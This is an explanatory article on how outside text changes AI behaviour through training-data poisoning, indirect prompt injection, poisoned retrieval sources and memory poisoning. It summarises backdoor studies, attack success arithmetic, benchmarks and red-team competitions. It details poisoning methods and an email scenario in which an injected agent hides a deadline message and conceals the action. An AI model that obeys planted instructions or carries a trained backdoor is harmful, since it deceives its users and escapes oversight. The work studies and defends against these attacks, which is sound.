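# Prompt injection, poisoned knowledge sources and memory poisoning: how outside content changes what AI systems do

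## What are the four routes, and who can use each?

Training-data poisoning, prompt injection, knowledge poisoning and memory poisoning are four ways to change what an AI system does by writing text that it will later take in. Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, covers all four. An attacker only needs somewhere to write the text, such as a web page, product review, email or shared document, and doesn't need access to the model's internals or a job at the company that runs it.

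The four routes work because a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, learns from other people's writing during training and reads more of it whenever it answers a question.

### Where outside text gets in

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text, much of it from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that efficient training of a model with 520 billion parameters may take 11 trillion tokens, which is more than anyone can read beforehand. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant by training it to imitate sample answers that people have written, then rewarding the kinds of answer that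 people prefer. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, but ordinary use does not change them.

From then on, anything new reaches the model through its context, which is all the text it receives when it produces an answer. The operator, the business that deploys the assistant, supplies a system prompt with standing instructions, and the user types a question. If the assistant has tools, such as a web browser or access to a mailbox, their results enter the context as text. A model that takes actions through tools is called an agent. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and copies the best-matching passages into the context alongside the question. Some also have persistent memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions that the system adds to the context in later ones.

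The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands typed into an ordinary form. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security non-profit OWASP, likewise said at a 2026 conference that no reliable mechanism enforces different levels of privilege for the system prompt, the user's question and the material an agent fetches (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

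### One kettle company, four routes

Suppose a company wants AI assistants to favour its kettles but has no influence over any developer or operator. Real businesses have tried the same thing.

The slowest option is to seed the training data. The company publishes pages praising its kettles wherever a developer's web crawler is likely to collect them. It could also take over pages that developers already use. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and change the content there. The company could also try to influence post-training, since developers sometimes gather examples and ratings from large numbers of people.

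The bias takes effect only after a developer has trained a model on the material and released it, but it can then reach everyone who uses the model. Taking the pages down at that point doesn't help, because the bias is in the model's weights and stays there until the developer trains it out or retires the model. The company might also try to create a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, the assistant might praise the kettles only in conversations about wedding presents. Weaknesses of this kind may be hard to detect, according to *Poison Training Data*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks maintained by the US non-profit MITRE.

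Hiding an instruction in a web page is much quicker. The company adds a sentence to its own product page, invisible to human visitors, telling AI assistants to rank its kettle first. This is indirect prompt injection, and the planted sentence is the payload. The company must be able to write something the assistant will read, which is easy here because it owns the page. The effect begins when an assistant opens the page and normally ends when the sentence drops out of the context. A new conversation is unaffected unless the assistant opens the page again.

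However, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) points out that a chat thread may run for a long time over several sessions, and the injected instruction can keep working for the rest of the thread. With agents, a successful injection can now cause real actions as well as a bad answer, and closing the conversation does not undo an action such as buying the kettle.

Or the company could post a review, under an invented customer's name, saying that its kettle outlasted every rival in a two-year test that never took place. This works only if the company can write to a collection that the assistant searches, such as a review site, a forum or a shop's product database. The effect begins when a shopper asks a question for which the search ranks the review highly enough to fetch it, and it recurs for every shopper who asks something similar. It stops when whoever maintains the collection removes the review from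 the search index, or when better matches push the review too far down the ranking to be fetched.

The last route is to have the assistant remember that a particular customer prefers the company's kettles. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who cannot read or edit an agent's memory, change its system prompt or pose as its user. They can still put text into web pages, documents, emails and tool results that the agent handles. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves something to memory, the saved entry is what the attacker wanted, and a later session retrieves it.

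So the effect is delayed, perhaps by weeks, until the customer asks about kitchen equipment in general. It occurs even if the original page is gone by then. The preference lasts until somebody deletes it or the system stops retrieving it. Memory poisoning usually affects few users, because many assistants keep a separate memory for each user, whereas a poisoned model or collection can affect many users at once.

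Anyone who can publish a web page can attempt all four. A single page might carry a hidden instruction, enter a search index, leave a note in an assistant's memory store and later end up in a training set. The routes differ in how much the attacker must leave to chance. The owner of a product page knows exactly what a visiting assistant will read, but can only hope that a developer's crawler collects the page for training data and that the developer's filters let it through. People who can write in more privileged places have better odds, such as a seller with a marketplace listing, an employee who can edit the company wiki or a contractor who rates answers for post-training.

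In the NIST taxonomy, these attackers have "training data control" or "resource control". Resource control means control over material that a model takes in at run time. Both differ from "query access", which any user has, and "model control", the ability to alter the weights. An operator who writes "recommend our kettles" into its own system prompt may be treating customers badly, but it is using control it already has.

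### False claims and false orders

Unlike the hidden sentence on the product page, which is an order, the invented review is a claim. An assistant that relies on the review has disobeyed nobody, since it searched for evidence and passed on what it found. A rule against following instructions found in web pages would therefore not stop the assistant from relying on the review.

Both kinds of content can arrive by more than one route. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers false or misleading information and injected instructions in a searchable collection, and its *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers both in material that an agent's tools fetch. Training data can contain a repeated falsehood or train a model to respond to a trigger.

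The difference causes defenders the most trouble in memory. Agents often work under a vague standing policy to save relevant or important information. In what Dash and colleagues call policy-conformant fact injection, the attacker writes a false claim that fits the policy, and the agent saves it without any command to do so. They class this as a weak-signal attack because the raw text contains no suspicious pattern. Strong-signal attacks contain one, such as an explicit command to remember something, and existing defences against prompt injection mainly check for such patterns.

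Orders are easier to police than claims, at least in principle. A defender can reject an order on a kettle page because of where it came from, without judging the kettle, since a product page has no authority over a shopper's assistant. To reject the review, someone has to find out whether the test took place or have a reason to distrust the reviewer. Some text also works as both a claim and an order. A stored note that the customer prefers one brand is worded as a claim about the customer, but an assistant that reads it before every recommendation will treat it much like a standing order.

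### Success rates and repeated attempts

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker intended. The rate depends heavily on what they count as success. Dash and colleagues measured an average rate of 50.46% across two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. They formally define success as the memory store ending up with the attacker's target text or a paraphrase of it, so their rate measures how often a memory was planted. A study that counted only completed purchases of the kettle could report a far lower rate for an equally dangerous attack.

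A low rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. Therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker's chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches 95% at the 299th. The same arithmetic applies when 100 shoppers' assistants each read the same hidden instruction once. On average one will comply, which may be worthwhile for a kettle company that pays nothing per attempt.

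Attempts are independent when the outcome of one doesn't affect the next, and real attempts seldom are. Repeated attempts that send the same text to the same model tend to have similar results. Suppose half of all assistants always block a given payload and the other half follow it 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant succeeds is about 43%, compared with about 63% if every attempt had an independent 1% chance. If one assistant in a hundred always complies and the rest never do, the chance stays at 1% however often the attacker tries.

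Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that favour the attacker. An attacker who can see which attempts fail can reword the payload each time, so p rises over successive attempts. A defender who notices the early failures can lower it again. The 63% illustrates why small percentages can matter, but it is a poor forecast for any particular system.

The formula also fits some routes better than others. A thousand poisoned pages in one training run count as a single attempt, because the developer trains the model on all of them together. Poisoning memory may take as many attempts as ordinary injection, but each success is worth more. A hidden instruction that works on one visit in a hundred lets the company influence that one conversation, and if the assistant stores the result, the company may influence the customer's later conversations as well.

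### What NIST, MITRE and OWASP call the routes

Security documents use overlapping names for these attacks, partly because their publishers classify the attacks for different purposes. NIST starts from the attacker's goals and capabilities. MITRE lists techniques so that defenders can describe an attack step by step. OWASP ranks risks for people who build applications. Its current Top 10 for language-model applications came out in August (OWASP, 2026).

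| Route | NIST, in Vassilev and colleagues | ATLAS, from MITRE | Top 10 lists from OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Data poisoning, including backdoor and targeted poisoning | Poison Training Data | Data and Model Poisoning |
| Injected prompts | Indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Prompt Injection |
| Tampered retrieval sources | Knowledge base poisoning, under indirect prompt injection | RAG Poisoning | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (closest match) |
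| Persistent memory | No separate category | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Prompt Injection; Memory and Context Poisoning in the list for agents |

NIST's placement of knowledge base poisoning is awkward, because a false document can change a system's output without injecting any instruction. In November 2026 the agency released a draft successor, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which keeps the older title and still sorts attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST also calls attacks on agents "agent hijacking", as in its January request for information in the Federal Register (2026).

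SC Media reports in *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* that OWASP ranks prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. (Embeddings are the numerical representations that many retrieval systems search.) OWASP's idea of prompt injection covers more than the kettle example. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines it to include a legitimate user's own input, and the 2026 entry now covers injections that persist in memory, according to the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

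OWASP (2025) gives memory its own category only in its separate list for agents, launched in December of that year. According to a summary, this category covers RAG stores as well as an agent's stored context, so its boundary differs from MITRE's.

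## How much poisoned training data does it take to change a model?

Until recently, researchers usually described the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. A typical experiment assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data. Developers train larger models on more text, so the same percentage means more documents for a larger model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

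Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tried. Their main backdoor only made models produce gibberish, but in a 2026 experiment, a more dangerous backdoor needed far more poisoned data to work reliably.

### How a model learns a trigger

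Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make each next token in the training text more probable. If a few hundred documents contain an odd string of characters followed by nonsense, each one pushes the weights towards predicting nonsense after that string. The model can learn this almost without making its other predictions worse, because the string appears nowhere else.

Clean documents do little to correct a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger, so they don't show the model what should follow it. This probably explains why a backdoor is so hard to dilute. Long training on clean documents can still gradually erase the association, since all documents adjust the same weights. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor.

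Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they don't contain the trigger, and without it a backdoored model behaves much like a clean one. If a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random three-token string has a one in 10^15 chance of matching it. Researchers have some methods for recovering unknown triggers, but these aren't part of standard benchmarks. When Souly and colleagues ran eight such benchmarks on a backdoored model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), its scores were all within one percentage point of the original's.

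### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

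Each poisoned document consisted of a passage from a genuine document, then the trigger, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. To test the finished models, the team added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the output rose. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. Picking each token at random from 50 equally likely options would give a perplexity of roughly 50. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

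With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed, so for this behaviour the threshold lies somewhere between the two. The poisoned share of the largest model's training data was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's 12 billion training tokens. The poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, yet the attack worked about as well.

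If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, larger training sets make the attack easier instead of offering some protection, because they draw on more places where an outsider can write. But the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the 520 billion in NIST's example, so applying the result to the largest models is an extrapolation.

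A second backdoor suggests that the pattern isn't limited to gibberish. The team took a version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data.

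### Poison in fine-tuning, and how it fades

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data during fine-tuning, which is part of post-training. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

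The researchers also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the German-switching backdoor through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. But fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach than the public web, because developers often get it from contractors and an attacker might have to become one.

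The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only if the training method stays the same. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, it rose from 20 to 90 as the team lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

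Backdoors from pretraining also faded, though more slowly. The team trained poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the German-switching backdoor weakened at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Training against the bad behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. This test favoured the defender because the examples taught the opposite of what the backdoor did. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor has to rely on ordinary safety training, which may not counter it.

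The main result has two large limits. First, the backdoor made models produce gibberish, a nuisance that users would notice and that wouldn't help a company that wants an assistant to recommend its kettles. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas testing whether a trigger makes a model accept harmful requests only makes sense once the model has been trained to refuse them. Second, the team didn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the post-training that a real developer would carry out.

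### A backdoor that survives post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works at a computer's command line. The agents first learned to imitate more than 140,000 sample answers, then were trained on human preferences about safety, and finally went through reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that software could check.

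The attack succeeded if the agent produced a particular unwanted command when the trigger was present. The team compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare-string trigger, a sequence of characters that never appears in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it in front of the agent. The team simulated this by placing the string in a support ticket, chat message or log extract attached to an unrelated task. This resembles indirect prompt injection, but the planted text contains no readable instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find nothing. The model's weights already encode the response to the trigger.

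An ordinary-string trigger is text that turns up in the victim's normal work. The team used file paths containing a particular company's name, so an employee could set off the backdoor by asking for help with their own files, without the attacker planting anything after training. The backdoor also worked on paths that weren't in the poisoned documents. After the first stage of post-training, its success rate in the 4-billion-parameter agent was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from those documents.

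These are the results at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs:

| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
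| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figures of 92.7% and 10.5% come from the more generous measure. Hu and colleagues generated 32 responses to each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if any response contained the command. They argue that this is justified because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For a user who makes one request, the single-try figures are the relevant ones.

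If every try with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the tries weren't independent, and the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts. An attacker would gain more from reaching many different tasks than from repeating the same one.

Some of the difference between the triggers may be due to the tasks. The prompts with ordinary strings were requests to set something up, where an extra command fits fairly naturally. For the rare string, the team used routine jobs such as checking files and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. A fairer comparison would use the same requests for both triggers.

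The poisoning clearly created a backdoor. Models trained without poison never produced the command. Poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to the rare-string tasks when the trigger was removed. The team doesn't describe a matching test in which setup requests contained a different path, so it is less certain how closely the ordinary-string backdoor depended on its exact trigger. The poisoning was not apparent from capability tests. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks with poison and 58.3% without.

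### Why prose worked better than examples

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the unwanted command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, in the style of a manual page, a forum answer or a note about a software change. The table above gives the results for the prose documents. The imitated conversations were far less effective. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, their success rate was 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one, even with 32 tries.

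The team suggests that a model learns a way of responding from examples and something more like a fact from prose. The many conversations in clean post-training can overwrite a habit the model picked up from poisoned ones. They don't correct a false belief about which command a situation requires, and the model can still act on that belief once it has learned to use tools.

Format probably matters too. Developers mark conversation turns with their own special symbols, and an outsider can't know which ones a future agent will use. A rule stated in prose doesn't depend on these symbols, but the examples did, so the team wrote the examples in 32 public formats. None of those formats matched the final agent's.

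Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the comparison was uneven, since the prose came in 50 styles and the examples in 20. Still, the gap is very large for the ordinary string. That is a problem for anyone who filters training data, because a filter can search for the markers in fake conversations, but a false sentence in a technical note looks like any other sentence.

Success also rose with model size, even though all three sizes trained on the same amount of text and poison. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training, which would fit earlier findings that larger models learn from fewer examples. But individual runs varied widely. With the ordinary string, success ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agents and from 87.9% to 96.7% for the 4-billion-parameter agents. With the rare string, the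 ranges for the three sizes overlap, so the trend is much less certain.

### Do the two experiments agree?

Hu and colleagues' poisoning rate of 0.1% in a set of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 that produced gibberish in every model. But they also tried lower rates. In one run with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, they cut the rate to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to 420,000.

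The backdoor barely worked. Given 32 tries at each prompt, the agent produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts. Across all tries, it did so 0.07% of the time, or in roughly 22 of 32,000 responses. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so some trace of the poison had survived. The exact 1.4% figure means little, because a run with 20 times as much poison had a slightly lower rate, 0.8%.

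The difference is larger when measured in documents. The poisoned texts in this experiment averaged about 200 tokens, so 500,000 tokens took 2,500 documents. The team also did five further runs with 250 documents, using various model sizes and both triggers, and the attack had a success rate of zero in all of them. Those 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the number Souly and colleagues used. Neither experiment shows whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens.

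The results are still compatible, because one team looked for gibberish straight after pretraining and the other looked for a specific command after three stages of clean training. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours would need more poisoned data. Their figure of 250 documents applies to one simple backdoor, and it would be a mistake to quote it for backdoors in general.

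Their broader claim, that the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their percentage of the training data, remains untested for agents. The main runs of Hu and colleagues can't test it because every model trained on the same total amount of text. In some extra runs, the larger models received more text. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rate in 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. With only one run at each size, these figures support neither the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant nor the idea that it rises steadily with scale.

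### False facts without a trigger

An attacker may want a model to repeat a falsehood to everyone. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested such an attack with medical misinformation in a study published in *Nature Medicine*. They inserted false, AI-written articles into The Pile, a popular training dataset. AHRQ, a US health agency, summarises the study in a notice titled *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

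Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the finding that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The misinformation consisted of 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. The low cost is striking, but the effect was modest and doesn't support Tangermann's claim that the whole model becomes compromised.

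Common medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work. This poisoning didn't use a trigger, so a more likely explanation is that a broad medical exam has few questions on the poisoned topic, and a small change there hardly affects the total score. The team also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the malicious content.

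The 2026 paper *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that the benchmark result is a reason not to rely mainly on such scores to judge safety. It also argues that indirect prompt injection is often the more pressing risk for deployed tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

Genuine articles about vaccines contradict false claims planted in the training data, but no genuine document shows what should follow a backdoor's secret trigger. A lie about an obscure product would therefore probably need less poisoned data than a lie about vaccines, because fewer genuine articles would contradict it, though this experiment doesn't test this.

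In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models prefer one brand, which is also the kettle company's aim. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

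When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the largest model preferred the promoted company 71.5% of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Further training on clean chat and safety examples reduced this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept more of its bias, with its gap falling from 18.6 points to 7.4.

Here the larger models lost more of the poison, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found. The studies differ in what they planted, how they measured it and which model sizes they trained, and nobody has isolated the cause of the opposite results. For now, it isn't safe to assume that every kind of poison persists more in larger models.

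### Can outsiders get their text into the training data?

All these experiments start with the poison already in the dataset, but an outsider first has to get it there. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could do this by buying expired domains that published datasets still point to, or by editing Wikipedia. They estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, a figure that Souly and colleagues cite. But most pretraining text comes from ordinary websites, and developers discard much of what they collect.

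Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would survive that process if the attacker posted it as public comments. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. About 71.9% of the planted comments survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for format, language and quality. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore:

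0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. By the same figures, an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if the sites accepted the posts and the crawler came back to collect them. Automated posting could reach either number.

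Planting enough documents for the more dangerous attack is much harder. At about 200 tokens per document, the 100 million tokens behind the 92.7% result would fill about 500,000 documents. If each random page has a 0.13% chance of success, an attacker would have to try about 385 million pages to plant that many. The planted comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain only a few per cent of the text that Souly and colleagues used.

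Graf and colleagues found that attackers can't use automated advertising to get text from other people's pages into training data, because the text that crawlers extract doesn't include the advertisement's content. They also studied synthetic rewriting, in which a developer has a model rephrase web text before training on it. This removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. The gibberish attack known for needing only 250 documents may therefore be one of the easier ones to remove.

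Filters that look for harmful content can also miss training data that makes a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

Graf and colleagues did not post anything on real websites, to avoid harming users, and they tested only one filtering pipeline. Spam protection could make the true chance lower than 0.13%, and a commercial developer's filters could raise or lower it. Their estimate shows the route is plausible, but it can't confirm claims that propaganda sites have already influenced chatbots.

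## Why do models follow instructions hidden in the text they read?

Prompt injection, unlike training-data poisoning, works on a model that nobody has tampered with. It works because developers train assistants to follow written instructions, and an assistant can't reliably identify who an instruction comes from.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. In many early examples, users typed text into a chatbot to override its standing instructions. Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that the attacker doesn't have to be the user. They put instructions into material that an application would later retrieve, a method they called indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on applications they had built and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They argued that once an application fetches arbitrary text and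 can call other services, an outsider can affect its users remotely.

### One sequence, several authors

The software that assembles an agent's context usually puts the system prompt first, then the user's request, then any tool results, and marks where each part came from. The model processes every token with the same weights, whoever wrote it, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

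The model favors the operator's tokens over a web page's only through learned tendencies, because nothing in this calculation formally ranks one above the other. During post-training, developers reward the model for following the system prompt when a user contradicts it, and for following the user when a document contradicts the user. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. The markers help the model apply the ranking, but they are also just tokens in the sequence, so they make some continuations less probable without ruling any out.

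Other tendencies help the attacker. In the examples used to train a model as an assistant, a clear request usually comes just before text that carries it out. A planted sentence that sounds like a request from the operator resembles the text the model learned to obey. Which tendency is stronger depends on the exact text the model reads, so rewording a failed attack can make it succeed.

Attackers often imitate the parts of the context that carry authority. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, sorted the attacks from a large public competition into 27 strategies. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. Imitations of the markers that separate speakers also worked comparatively well on GPT and Claude models. Software can block the real marker tokens in outside text, but it can't easily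 block text that looks similar.

### How a marketing email hides a deadline

In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The model can't see the mailbox directly, so it outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its inputs. The software runs the function and adds the result to the model's context. The result includes a real message about a contract deadline and a fake marketing email from the attacker, which contains instructions to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary.

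The model now predicts what comes next. If the planted instructions influence that prediction more than the user's request does, the model outputs a second tool call, which marks the deadline message as read. The software runs this call as it ran the first, because the model has permission to manage the mailbox and the call doesn't record whose words led to it. The model then writes a tidy summary of the other emails, and the user misses the deadline.

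Marking emails as read is hard to spot as a harmful action because mail assistants do it all the time. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to the agent's task. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Prompt injection does resemble SQL injection. A badly written shop website builds a database command by pasting in whatever the customer typed, so a customer who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap for the name, and the database parses the command before filling the gap, so it always treats the customer's text as a value.

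David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a similar fix. A database treats commands and values differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token, without making that distinction, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges, though ordinary confused deputies can be fixed.

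The comparison also fails because a user may well want an agent to follow outside instructions, such as a setup guide or a request in a colleague's email, whereas a shop never wants a customer's name to act as a command. AgentDyn, a recent benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes tasks with helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that perfectly separated instructions from data would fail at such tasks. Someone would still have to decide, for each request, which outside instructions serve it.

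### How AgentDojo scores an agent

An agent could avoid injections in email by never opening any, but then it couldn't help with email. Tests therefore need to measure whether an agent still does its job. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) introduced a widely used benchmark that does this, with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Each test case pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

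In AgentDojo, the agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel-booking service or Slack workspace, and its actions change that environment. The injection is placed where an outsider's text would appear, such as in the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code rather than a language model checks what happened, for example whether the agent sent a particular email or transferred money.

An attacked run can end in four ways:

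| | Attacker's goal not achieved | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **User's task completed** | The agent resisted and did its job | The user may notice nothing wrong |
| **User's task not completed** | The agent may have stopped at anything suspicious | The attacker diverted the agent |

The attack success rate covers only the right-hand column, so an overly cautious agent can score as well as a good one. Measuring task success as well helps tell them apart. AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can carry out the attacker's goal when it is presented as a user request. If the agent can't, its failure to carry out that goal under attack may reflect a lack of ability rather than resistance to the attack.

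Debenedetti and colleagues described their original attacks as relatively simple, so a low score against those attacks is weak evidence of how an agent would fare against an attacker who studies it and tries again.

### What tests of recent models found

Dziemian and colleagues ran their competition on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models from late 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants could read the conversation beforehand, knew exactly which action they had to cause and could revise their text after seeing the agent's response. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

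Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, including in August 2026, and a three-week bug bounty now pays people to attack production agents, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan also turns successful entries into a benchmark that developers use in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

The most detailed recent figures come from two September 2026 system cards, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic followed Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November. Both developers also use automated attackers. Anthropic's is Shade, which Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios themselves, with earlier Claude models as targets, and then runs unchanged against newer ones. OpenAI has GPT-Red and uses the same approach to train its models to resist attacks.

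| Test and model | Attempts | Adaptive? | Safeguards outside the model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition, 13 models of late 2025 | 271,588 in total | Yes, by people | Not specified | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 | 15 per scenario | No, 1,804 saved attacks | General classifiers on, injection detectors off | 1.0% chance of at least one success |
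| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-6 Astra | 15 per scenario | No, 1,810 saved attacks | On | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
| GPT-Red, GPT-6 Astra | Average per query | Automated attacker | Not specified | 0.21% |
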